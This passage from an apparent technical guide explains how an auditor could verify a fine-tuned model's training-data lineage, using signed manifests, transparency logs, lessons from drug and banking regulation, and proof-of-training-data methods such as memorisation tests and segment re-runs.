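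They also argue that the log can reveal undeclared dependencies and deliberate omissions, but this is true only of files that pass through the monitored pipeline. If the insurer used D to label claims on another computer, Atlas would record the labelled file as an input but would have no record of D. Atlas also depends on the log's operator being honest, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect some model vendors to run their own logs. If the insurer ran the log for P, it would control the evidence against itself. The hospital or a regulator should run the log, or at least save its roots regularly.

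### A manifest for P

A manifest is a list of files and facts about them, which the insurer signs as a whole. Here is a short one for P, with each hash cut to four characters:

```
 1  Output        P, LoRA matrices   hash 7c1e
 2  Parent        B                  hash a904
 3  Data          C, version 3       root 5be2, 163,840,000 tokens
 4  Made from     claims export      hash 11d7, by clean.py, hash 2f60
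 5  Other models  none
 6  Code          train.py           hash e83b, environment hash 90fa
 7  Settings      10,000 steps, 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step,
                  two passes over C, LoRA width 16, seed 4127
 8  Checkpoints   100                root c66d
 9  Disclosure    complete
10  Plan logged   4 May 2026         log entry 48210
11  Signed        models@insurer.example, 9 May 2026
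```

The auditor can check each line, but every check leaves something open:

| Line | What the auditor does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hashes the delivered file | Whether the live service uses it |
| 2 | Gets B from its publisher and hashes it | Whether training started from B |
| 3 | Rebuilds the hash tree from the sealed copy of C and counts the tokens | Whether the insurer also used other data |
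| 4 | Runs clean.py on the export and compares the result with C | How the claims system got its contents |
| 5 | Searches the code for calls to other models and questions staff | Whether a model labelled claims before the export |
| 6 | Hashes the code and environment, then reads the code | Whether the insurer ran this code |
| 7 | Compares the number of tokens processed with the size of C | Whether the insurer used these settings |
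| 8 | Hashes the 100 checkpoints | Whether this training run produced them |
| 9 | Looks for inputs that the code uses and the manifest omits | Whether there were inputs outside the code |
| 10 | Asks the log for proof of the entry and its date | Whether the insurer followed the plan |
| 11 | Verifies the signature against the insurer's account | Whether the signed claims are true |

For line 7, the auditor multiplies 10,000 steps by 32 sequences by 1,024 tokens and gets 327,680,000 tokens. This is exactly twice the size of C, as expected for two passes. A mismatch would suggest missing data or a mistake in the record. But the total would be the same if the insurer replaced 1% of the claims in each pass with hospital records of the same length.

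Line 1 can fail for an innocent reason. To run P faster, the insurer may have added the product of the thin matrices to B's weights and saved the result as one large file, which has a different hash. The auditor can repeat the addition with the same software and number format, then compare the results. The check is simpler if the insurer lists both files in the manifest.

Suppose the insurer started from D. It can copy B's real hash into line 2, and the auditor's copy of B will match. The rest of the manifest can pass too, because none of these checks connects B to the finished weights. If D labelled the claims before the export, line 3 contains the root of C′ and line 4 contains the hash of an export that already includes D's scores. Both match their files. Only lines 5 and 9 are false, and these lines, which contain no hashes, matter most for the hospital's rule.

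A valid signature on the manifest shows that someone with control of the insurer's account approved this exact text, and the log shows that the entry existed by a certain date. They don't show that the insurer told the truth or listed everything it used.

The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this limit. It recommends that users decide whose claims they trust, then verify the signatures, and later reduce their trust in anyone found to have signed a false claim. The risk of losing trust gives a supplier with thousands of customers a reason to be honest, but it is a weaker deterrent for an insurer that needs to deceive only one auditor. The signed manifest still helps the hospital, because the insurer can't later change its account of how it made P. If a test on the weights shows that P descends from D, the hospital has a dated statement, signed by the insurer, that contradicts the test result.

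### Refusing models without records

An organisation can refuse to run any model whose record fails these checks. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that does this automatically before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. It checks that the file format is safe to load, verifies any Sigstore signatures and in-toto statements, and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and logs the reasons. In their example, the gate quarantines a downloaded checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded, and it lists what is missing.

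This design has no measured results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on known kinds of attack, measuring how many steps of each attack trigger a check, how much delay the gate adds and how often it stops harmless files. They do not claim it would catch an attacker who adapts to it.

A gate in front of the insurer's pricing service could reject any model whose chain of records includes H or D, and quarantine any model whose chain has a gap. Quarantine suits the hospital's rule, under which P fails if the insurer can't account for a step. But the gate would admit P if a false manifest passed every check. The insurer's staff would normally operate the gate, so the auditor should set the gate's policy and receive a copy of every decision. Even then, staff could send applications to a model that never went through the gate.

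### How common these records are

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. Complete lineage records are probably even rarer, because naming a dataset in a model's description is much easier than keeping a signed record with hashes.

Signing has spread further on some other sites. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle to build model signing into that site. Hugging Face lets developers sign the changes they upload, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found no stated policy on signing there. A signed upload identifies the uploader's account, which may not belong to whoever trained the model.

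The insurer may therefore have full records for P and none for B. That gap doesn't matter if B is provably older than H. If B is newer, signed records for the fine-tuning run can't rule out that H reached P through B, so the auditor needs evidence from B's developer.

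## How drug makers and banks prove where their data came from

The hospital suspects the insurer, but the insurer writes P's manifest. Regulators of medicines and banks have faced the same problem for decades, because drug factories write their own batch records and banks calculate their own risk figures. Inspectors still learn a lot from these records, partly because of record-keeping habits that an AI developer could copy, and partly because of legal powers and physical facts that help a lineage audit much less.

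### What a drug maker has to write down

Companies that sell medicines in the US must follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the minimum standards that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) uses the acronym ALCOA to explain the standards for records. Data should be attributable to a person, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original (or a true copy) and accurate. A longer version common in the industry, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. An enduring record lasts for the whole retention period, and an available one is ready when an inspector asks for it.

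P's manifest falls short on the first criterion. Its signature belongs to models@insurer.example, an address that several employees may share. The FDA objects to shared logins in drug laboratories because nobody can tell which person made an entry. The manifest is also only partly contemporaneous. The insurer logged its plan before training but signed the rest five days later, whereas a drug maker must document each step while performing it. To produce a comparable record for P, the insurer would have to log each file as the training script loaded it.

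US regulations require laboratories to keep "complete data derived from all tests". Even when a laboratory has a sound scientific reason to discard a result, the FDA expects the batch record to contain the original figure and the investigation that justified discarding it. An insurer under the same rule would keep its abandoned training runs alongside the successful one, with a reason for abandoning each.

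Laboratories have found ways around this. Some ran real samples as supposed equipment checks, saw whether they passed, and only then began the official test. The FDA has cited this practice in warning letters. An insurer could do much the same by training several versions of P as unlogged "experiments" and logging a plan only for the one it liked. The FDA's remedy for paper forms is for laboratories to issue them in numbered sets and account for every form, including spoiled ones. Numbering every training plan in a log applies the same idea, but it gives less protection than a laboratory gets by locking up its blank forms, because an insurer can always start another run on another computer.

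### Audit trails and electronic signatures

Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, in force since 1997, sets the conditions under which electronic records and signatures can replace paper ones. Systems that hold these records must keep an audit trail, which the FDA defines as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that makes it possible to reconstruct how another record was created, changed or deleted. Changes to a record may not hide earlier entries.

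Chromatography separates a sample into its ingredients and draws a peak for each on a chart. An analyst can make the peak for an impurity look smaller by moving the chart's baseline, so the audit trail has to include the analyst's name, the time of the run, the settings used to measure the peaks, and any reprocessing. The FDA also expects a written justification for the reprocessing, and recommends that the administrator who can change files and settings be independent of the people whose work the system records.

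A signature under Part 11 must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. It must also be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another one. Cryptographic signing tools create a stronger link than a password system does. However, the signature on P's manifest has no stated meaning. The insurer could fix that by having the engineer who prepared the claims sign lines 4 and 5, and a senior manager sign the word "complete" in line 9, so that any false entry would be a false statement by the person who signed it.

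A well-designed system can accurately record the wrong process. The FDA gives the example of software that manages production in a factory. Checking that the software works does not show that a particular recipe in it has the right calculations, so the manufacturer has to check each recipe as well. A training platform with an excellent audit trail has the same limitation, so the auditor still needs to read the insurer's script.

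The EU's counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the 2011 version, manufacturers should use a risk assessment to decide whether to build in an audit trail, which is a softer requirement than the US one. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft replacement. It is 19 pages long, compared with five for the current annex, according to *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22* by Danilo Maruccia, a consultant. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) lists two companion drafts, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. The public could comment on all three until 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to finish revising Annex 11 in the last quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing, a specialist publisher. IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor, reported that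 no final text had replaced the drafts by August 2026.

According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, draft Annex 22 would require manufacturers to define a model's purpose, choose suitable performance measures and ensure the quality of the training data. The draft excluded generative AI and large language models from critical uses in manufacturing. Many commenters opposed a categorical ban, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing it. The agency scheduled a workshop on the subject for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

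The draft also imposes, in effect, a small domain restriction, because data used to test a model may not be used to train it. A manufacturer must set the test data aside before training begins or collect it afterwards. It must also log every access to the test data and keep staff who have seen it from training the same model. If the company is too small for that, those staff must work with a colleague who has not seen the data. An inspector checking this rule faces the same question as the hospital, on a smaller scale. To answer it, the draft relies on access controls and logs rather than on finding traces of the test data in the finished model.

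### Weighing what goes in and what comes out

US rules require drug makers to record, for each batch, the equipment used, the lot number and weight of every ingredient, the test results, and the people who performed and checked each significant step. If an ingredient lot later turns out to be contaminated, the manufacturer can find and recall every batch that contains it.

The record also has to balance. Suppose a factory mixes 500 kilograms of powder and presses it into tablets of 500 milligrams each:

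```
In:      active ingredient      100.0 kg
         filler                 400.0 kg
         total                  500.0 kg

Out:     985,000 tablets        492.5 kg
         2,000 lab samples        1.0 kg
         dust and breakage        5.0 kg
         total                  498.5 kg

Missing:                          1.5 kg  (0.3%)
```

If a factory could have made a million tablets and packed 985,000, it reached 98.5% of the theoretical yield. One person calculates this percentage and a second person checks it. If a machine does the calculation, one person still has to check the result. If the percentage falls outside limits set in advance, the manufacturer has to investigate. The manufacturer also reconciles its stock of each ingredient and compares the number of printed labels it issued with the numbers used and returned.

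An undeclared batch of tablets is difficult to hide. Another million tablets would need another 100 kilograms of active ingredient, and the supplier's invoices would show that the factory had bought it. To hide the batch, the manufacturer would have to falsify its stock records and persuade the supplier to falsify the invoices.

Total weight alone does not reveal substitution, because replacing ten kilograms of active ingredient with ten of filler leaves it unchanged. The token count in P's manifest would likewise miss a swap of equal size. Drug makers detect substitution by chemically testing tablets for the active ingredient. No comparable test on a model's weights can measure what share of its training data came from hospitals.

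### Backdated tests at Ranbaxy

A manufacturer supports a medicine's expiry date with stability tests, in which it stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them every few months. In May 2013 Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary of an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty in a US federal court to felony charges that included lying to the FDA about such tests.

The false statements concerned antibiotics from the company's factory in Dewas, India. Ranbaxy had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates in its annual reports. It had run some tests on the same day, or within days of each other, when they should have been months apart. Many samples had spent unknown periods in a refrigerator, where a drug may deteriorate more slowly than on a shelf. The company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

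Someone who read only Ranbaxy's annual reports would have seen tests at the proper intervals. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive at the company, took evidence of falsified data to the FDA and later filed a whistleblower lawsuit. He received about $48.6 million of the settlement under a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

Insiders could also help enforce a domain restriction. If D labelled the insurer's claims, at least one engineer probably knows. The hospital's contract could forbid retaliation and require the insurer to give its staff a way to report this directly to the auditor. The FDA requires a drug maker to investigate any tip about falsified data within its documented quality system, which leaves a record for the next inspector.

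### Tracing a figure through a bank

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, large banks struggled to add up their risks because the figures were in incompatible systems. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, responded in January 2013 with the principles known as BCBS 239. Eleven apply to banks and three to supervisors, according to *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026). The largest banks had three years to comply.

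The principles make data lineage a practical concern. Suppose a bank reports that it would lose €40 million if an airline failed. Some of that comes from loans in a Frankfurt system, and the rest from contracts in a London system, converted from pounds. With good lineage, the bank can trace the figure to both sources and find, for example, that someone used last month's exchange rate. In its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024), the European Central Bank expects the banks it supervises to document lineage for each attribute, typically a column in a table, from data capture through every transformation.

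In June 2022, supervisors rated only two of 31 of the world's most important banks as fully compliant with all of the Basel Committee's principles for risk data. No principle had full compliance from all 31, and several banks still lacked complete data lineage. These ratings, the latest count, appear in the Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). Its *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) gives no new count, but says lineage is still a challenge because of old systems, scattered data and the work of keeping the documentation current.

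The ECB has found much the same. None of the 25 banks in a review it launched in 2016 fully followed the principles. It describes large-scale miscalculations of important risk ratios, caused partly by inconsistent data and extensive manual adjustments. Monthly risk reports often took 40 or more working days to produce. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) reports that progress remains slow and that the average score for risk data has not improved on the previous year.

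This record is a reason not to ask the insurer for the lineage of all its data. A rule about one model requires much less, since P has one declared parent, one dataset and one training script. But C came from the insurer's claims system, the kind of old, much-modified system in which banks lose track of their data. Line 4 of P's manifest, the origin of the claims export, may therefore be the hardest to document honestly. The ECB wants banks to include spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves, and any manual workarounds. D's risk scores could easily enter the claims system through such a file.

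Banks also trace lineage for a different purpose from the hospital's. They start from a reported figure and work back to its sources to find errors. For banks, "completeness" means that the report includes all the important risks, which a supervisor can check by comparing the total with the bank's accounts. The hospital wants to know that a source was left out, and there is no ledger that would have to record the use of H.

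The ECB's treatment of gaps is useful, though. Poor data may lead a bank to underestimate its risks, so the ECB expects the bank to add a margin of caution to its calculations. Bad records then cost the bank money even if nobody can show which figures are wrong. Clause 5 of the hospital's rule is similar but harsher, because P fails the audit if the insurer can't account for a dataset.

### Records that brokers cannot rewrite

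US securities firms have to keep many of their business messages for three years and their main ledgers for six. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets how they must store these records. For about 25 years, firms storing them electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC added an alternative in October 2022. A firm can now use an ordinary system if its audit trail allows someone to re-create the original of any record that an employee changed or deleted. The firm must also name either an outside party or a senior executive who commits to giving regulators access to the records.

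A store that no one can alter protects only the records that are put into it. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email for almost three years, and that the firm had preserved none of these messages. These employees included managers whose job was to enforce the rules. The firm paid the SEC $125 million, and the agency later fined dozens of other firms for similar failures. A transparency log for AI training has the same gap, because it contains no record of work that the insurer did elsewhere.

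### Guidance on banks' models

US bank regulators also have guidance on models themselves, the quantitative methods that banks use for decisions such as lending. From 2011 the main document was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. Under it, regulators expected "effective challenge", meaning review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to criticise a model and get it changed. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, describes SR 11-7 as a de facto standard outside banking, including among insurers.

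On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". RiskTemplate says that the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI and that banks should prepare for separate guidance on AI.

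The new letter would therefore give the hospital little support even if a bank had built P, since P is a fine-tuned language model. The hospital can still require effective challenge in its contract. The insurer would have to name a reviewer outside the pricing team, give them access to the training records, and get their written approval before using P to set any prices.

### Barriers between people

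Banks face a restriction similar to the domain restriction. The staff who advise a company on a merger know facts that would move its share price, and traders at the same bank could profit from them. US law requires securities firms to maintain and enforce written policies to prevent the misuse of such information. Firms use separate offices and computer systems for the two groups, and log each time someone on the trading side receives confidential information. Compliance staff keep lists of companies the firm has inside knowledge about, and watch for unusual trades in those companies' shares.

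Goldman Sachs paid $22 million in April 2012 to settle charges by the SEC and an industry regulator over a weak barrier between its research analysts and its traders. The analysts had shared their best trading ideas with the traders at weekly "huddles", and the firm passed some of these ideas on to favoured clients. Analysts might have revealed that they were about to change a published rating, and Goldman did too little to monitor trading before such changes. The inadequate barrier was itself a violation, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone had traded on a leaked rating.

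The hospital could use the same approach. Proving that P descends from D may be very difficult, but proving that the pricing team had a login to the server that stores D is fairly easy. The rule could gain a sixth clause:

6. The people and computers that prepare data for P, train it or run it have no access to H, to any model that descends from H, or to the outputs of such a model. The insurer logs all access to these and reports any exception to the auditor within five days.

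An insurer would break this clause by leaving the server open, regardless of what happened to P. The auditor can check compliance before training starts by reading the access settings and trying to reach D from the pricing team's machines. The clause would not stop an employee who obtained a copy of D privately, just as J.P. Morgan's systems did not capture messages on personal phones.

### Why inspectors can rely on the records

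| | Drug makers | Banks and securities firms | The insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Batch records until at least a year after the medicine expires | Three or six years for many securities records | Until two years after withdrawing P, under clause 5 |
| Inspection | The FDA can arrive without notice | Supervisors inspect on site and test reporting at short notice | Whatever the contract allows |
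| Personal liability | Executives can face criminal conviction | The ECB can remove board members | None, unless the contract or a statute creates it |
| Independent staff | A quality unit can reject a batch | A validation unit and internal auditors | An outside reviewer, if the hospital demands one |
| Cross-checks | Weights, stored samples, suppliers' invoices | Accounts and trading partners' records | Hashes, token counts, records of computing |

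Personal liability is unusually strict in US food and drug law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over food that rodents had contaminated in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to, not that he took part in it. His fine was just $250, but the precedent gives food and drug executives a reason to check conditions in their warehouses. The head of an insurer, by contrast, has little reason to ask how someone labelled a training set. The contract could require a named executive to certify line 9 of the manifest, but a false certificate would be a crime only if a statute made it one or the insurer had to send the certificate to a regulator.

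Unannounced inspections give companies less time to remove evidence. The FDA has long inspected US factories without notice, but it usually warned foreign ones in advance. In May 2025 it announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad. An inspector at a drug factory can see the production line, the waste bins and the staff at work, but an auditor would learn less from visiting the insurer's data centre. At 10,000 tokens per second, D could process the 163,840,000 tokens of C in about four and a half hours on a rented machine. If C has a million claims and each risk score takes four bytes, the scores would fit in a four-megabyte file. By the time an auditor arrived, only that file might remain, and it would look like any other column of numbers.

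Independent review staff are easier for AI developers to adopt. A drug maker's quality unit reviews the production records before a batch is released and has the legal authority to reject it. The ECB expects banks to have a validation unit independent of the people who produce the data, and internal auditors to review that unit's work. These employees see much more of the daily work than an outside auditor could, but they depend on the company for their salaries, so the hospital should have the right to question them without their managers present.

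### Copies and mixtures

The insurer could adopt drug makers' record-keeping rules almost unchanged, including individual signatures, audit trails, numbered plans and the duty to keep failed runs. Most of these rules would take little extra work to follow, because the computers already track which files they load and when. The rules would prevent careless mistakes and make it harder to alter the records after a dispute begins.

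Reconciliation works poorly for data because copying doesn't use up the original. A factory that diverts ten kilograms of an ingredient has ten kilograms less, but an insurer can copy H without changing the hospital's file or needing a new invoice from a supplier. Computing power can be accounted for, since a processor can do only so much work in an hour, but this shows how much training took place, not which data went into it.

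A drug maker can't remove a contaminant from a finished tablet, so it destroys the batch. The insurer similarly can't cut out the part of P that came from H, because a training step on one batch of records can adjust all 26 million or so numbers in P's thin matrices, and later steps adjust them again. The sensible remedy is a recall, as it is for drugs. If the auditor finds that a model descends from H, the insurer withdraws it and everything made from it, then retrains from the last clean checkpoint. The insurer can do this only if its lineage records are good enough to identify the descendants.

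Drug makers must also keep reserve samples, which are sealed packages from each batch that a laboratory can test years later if someone questions the original results. The insurer's equivalent is the sealed copy of C, together with the code, the settings and the 100 checkpoints. Unlike stored tablets, these do not decay, and an auditor can use them to repeat part of the training as well as to test the model.

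## Re-running parts of the training

An auditor who has a sealed copy of C, the training code and P's 100 checkpoints can repeat the insurer's training. To check segment 38, they load checkpoint 37, train it for 100 steps on the data the insurer declared for that segment, and compare the result with checkpoint 38. A clear mismatch means that the insurer's record of the segment is wrong. But repeating a whole run can take as much computation as the original, so auditors may have to check only a sample of segments. Even when the record is accurate, the repeated training can produce slightly different weights, so the auditor must decide how large a difference to accept.

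### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed a check of this kind, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which examples it used in between. The auditor repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. A segment passes if the resulting weights are within a set distance of the saved ones.

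The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest runs and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Jia and colleagues measured both on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When they repeated a complete training run with the same starting weights, data order and settings, the two resulting models were about 95% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated a single step from a saved checkpoint, the figure was about 0.1%. Auditors therefore compare short segments and start each one from the developer's checkpoint, so that small differences can't build up.

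A model that starts from another model's weights also needs a proof for that earlier model, and so on back to random weights. The chance of wrongly rejecting an honest lineage grows with each model in the chain. If the auditor accepts each honest record 98% of the time, an honest lineage of five models passes only about 90% of the time.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues broke this scheme and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

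### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning only had to stop cheats who wanted to use less computing power than honest training takes, such as someone who had stolen a finished model. The insurer, by contrast, has already used the computing power needed to train P, and it might use a good deal more to hide where the data came from.

Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which is a procedure for convincing an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. It has to meet two conditions:

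- If the developer reports the true dataset, the auditor accepts it with high probability.
- If the developer reports any other dataset, the auditor rejects it with high probability, even if the developer has done every computation that is feasible in practice.

The developer gives the auditor a training transcript, which consists of the declared data in order, the code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints. A false transcript could pass if the auditor fails to notice that the checkpoints don't follow from the declared data, or if the developer finds a second dataset that leads to the same weights. Choi and colleagues offer tests against both, but say the tests do not provably meet the researchers' own definition.

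To block the second route, the developer has to derive the random seed, the number behind every "random" choice in a run, from hashes of the data:

```
seed = hash( hash(d1), hash(d2), ..., hash(dn), r )
```

Here d1 to dn are the training examples, and r is a random number the developer picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The auditor can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

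P's manifest lists the seed 4127, which the insurer chose freely. Under this scheme, the seed would come from C. If the insurer later swapped one claim for another, C would change, and with it the seed and the order of the training data. P's checkpoints would then fit the new order no better than they would fit a random one. The seed also sets the starting values of LoRA's thin matrices, so the insurer couldn't choose convenient ones.

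### Memorisation tests

To find out whether the checkpoints follow the declared order, the auditor measures what each checkpoint has just learned. A model's loss on a text is a measure of how badly it predicts that text, so a lower loss is better. Choi and colleagues define a memorisation score for an example d and a checkpoint W:

```
M(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out examples − loss of W on d
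```

The held-out examples are similar texts that the developer did not train on. They come from the end of the shuffled order, so the developer can't pick them by hand.

Suppose checkpoint 37 has an average loss of 2.00 on held-out claims and a loss of 2.01 on one claim from segment 38. The score is −0.01, so the model predicts this claim about as well as the average held-out claim. At checkpoint 38, the two losses are 1.99 and 1.87, and the score is 0.12. The increase of 0.13 suggests the insurer trained on the claim in segment 38.

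The score peaks at this point because each training step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss on that step's examples. Part of this change helps the model predict claims in general, which also lowers the held-out loss. The rest fits details of those particular examples. Later steps adjust the same weights to fit other examples and gradually overwrite these details, so the score declines.

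A single example is weak evidence because some claims are easier to predict than others, so the auditor samples many. At any checkpoint, half of all training examples have a jump above the median. If the declared order is correct, clearly more than half of the latest segment's examples do. If the order were wrong, the chance of finding at least 70 of 100 sampled examples above the median would be about one in 25,000.

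Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Each segment's average score was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it, and the pattern was still visible when they tested only 1% of the examples.

The test needs little computing power because of that sampling. For each segment, the auditor measures the loss four times, each time on a sample 1% the size of the segment. Two measurements use the segment's own examples, before and after training, one uses held-out examples, and one uses examples from the whole training set. Measuring the loss on an example takes about a third as much computing power as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or the 1.3% of the computing power used in the original training mentioned earlier.

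The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the steps become smaller. These experiments covered pretraining, so an auditor would need to confirm that the effect also appears in a LoRA run like P's before relying on it.

### Missing data and extra data

The insurer might skip some claims to make room for hospital records without changing the token count. Skipped claims behave like held-out ones, so the auditor can estimate the most there could be. The auditor finds the jump in score that 10% of held-out claims fall below. If the insurer trained on all of segment 38, far fewer than 10% of that segment's claims should fall below the same level. If 2% do, the insurer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment, because 10% of a skipped fifth would already make up 2% of the segment.

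On GPT-2, this estimate distinguished complete segments from segments with 5% of the data missing, the smallest share that Choi and colleagues tested. An insurer that replaced 1% of the claims might therefore go undetected. The estimate is also only an upper limit, so the auditor has to re-run a suspicious segment to confirm that data is missing.

Extra data is harder to find. Liu and Sharma confirmed in their own tests that the memorisation method does not reliably detect it, so the auditor has to re-run a segment that contains it. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, the weights moved unusually far during that segment, which gave the auditor a reason to re-run it. If a developer spreads the extra data over most of the run, a few randomly chosen segments will probably include some of it.

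They acknowledge that these defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This case matters most to the hospital, since its rule forbids even one record. One hospital record among the 3,200 sequences in a segment is about 0.03% of that segment's training examples, and its effect on the weights may well be smaller than the differences between honest runs.

### How many segments to re-run

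Suppose that *s* of P's 100 segments contain undeclared data and that the auditor re-runs *q* segments at random. The chance that the auditor picks at least one false segment is

```
1 − C(100 − s, q) / C(100, q)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one false segment and 20 re-runs, the chance is 20%. With five false segments, the auditor misses all of them with probability 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or 32%, so the chance of picking at least one is about 68%.

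| False segments | 5 re-runs | 20 re-runs | 50 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 42% | 90% | 99.9% |

The auditor has to re-run 95 of the 100 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a single false one. Sampling therefore works well against widespread cheating but poorly against a developer who needs to falsify only one segment. One segment of P's run can hold 3,200 hospital records of 1,024 tokens each.

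False segments are easier to miss in longer runs. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives the example of a run with 2,500 segments, five of them false. An auditor who re-runs 50 segments has a 90% chance of missing all five.

Berghoff also stresses that the developer must not know in advance which segments the auditor will choose. The insurer should therefore commit to every checkpoint before the auditor draws the segments, for example by using the numbers from the next public lottery. A developer could also misstate the number of steps in a segment, declaring 100 when there were thousands, and the auditor can't be sure of the number without re-running that segment.

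All these percentages assume that re-running a false segment always exposes it. That is true only if honest re-runs give exactly the same weights.

### Why identical runs differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. For example, if a computer that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000. Adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But if it first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,000.8 to 1,001.

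A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums among many small processors. In *DASH* (2026), Qiang, Chen and colleagues explain how this affects attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. During training, the usual software adds the partial results in whatever order the processors finish, which varies from run to run. The order changes the result only slightly, but the next step starts from the altered weights, and over thousands of steps two runs of the same training drift apart.

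Developers can prevent this by fixing the order, but some processors then have to wait for others. Qiang and colleagues report that the fixed-order mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, reduces speed by up to 37.9% in the part of training that computes how to change the weights. Their own schedule runs up to 1.28 times as fast as that mode. They say repeatable training is increasingly standard in industry because engineers use it to find out why a run went wrong.

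The slowdown from making training repeatable has since become very small, at least for one model. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that repeatable training steps for a Llama model with a billion weights took within 0.5% of the usual time. Three runs from scratch, each of 2,000 steps, produced weights identical to the last bit. If these results hold for larger models, an insurer will find it hard to argue that repeatable training costs too much.

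Fixing the order on one type of chip doesn't make another type give the same result, because different types divide the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but training on three different types produced different models, even with the same seed, software and settings.

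Srivastava and colleagues solve this by computing with extra digits and rounding after each layer of the network. The two chips then nearly always round to the same number. But if a value lies almost exactly halfway between two numbers, one chip might round up and the other down. The developer therefore logs the direction of rounding, and the auditor copies it when the value is close to the halfway point. They reproduced the training of an image classifier and the fine-tuning of a 117-million-weight GPT-2 exactly across all three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer, and the repeat took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

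The rounding logs took at least 18 megabytes per step for GPT-2, with only 512 tokens in each step. P's steps have 64 times as many tokens, so even if P were as small as GPT-2, logs for its 10,000 steps would take about 11.5 terabytes. In practice the auditor should rent the same type of chip that the insurer used. P's manifest has a hash of the software environment but doesn't name the chip, so the rule should also require the manifest to name the chip type.

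### Settling a disagreement

Suppose the auditor repeats all of P's run and gets different weights, but the insurer says the auditor made a mistake. *Verde* (2025), by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of them from the computing company Gensyn, describes how a referee with very little computing power can decide who is right.

The insurer and the auditor each publish the hashes of their 100 checkpoints. If the hashes agree up to checkpoint 37 and differ at checkpoint 38, both parties repeat segment 38 and publish a hash after each of its 100 steps. If the first difference comes at step 42, they list the hashes of every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation where the two parties started with the same numbers but got different answers, and recomputes only that one.

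This works only if honest parties always get identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that performs additions in the same order on every type of GPU. Training a one-billion-weight Llama model with it took about 60% longer. That is much slower than repeatable training on a single type of chip, but the library lets the insurer, auditor and referee use different hardware.

With 100 checkpoints, each party has to repeat less than 1.1% of the run to settle a dispute. For a full model with eight billion weights, the checkpoints take up a few terabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for P's thin matrices.

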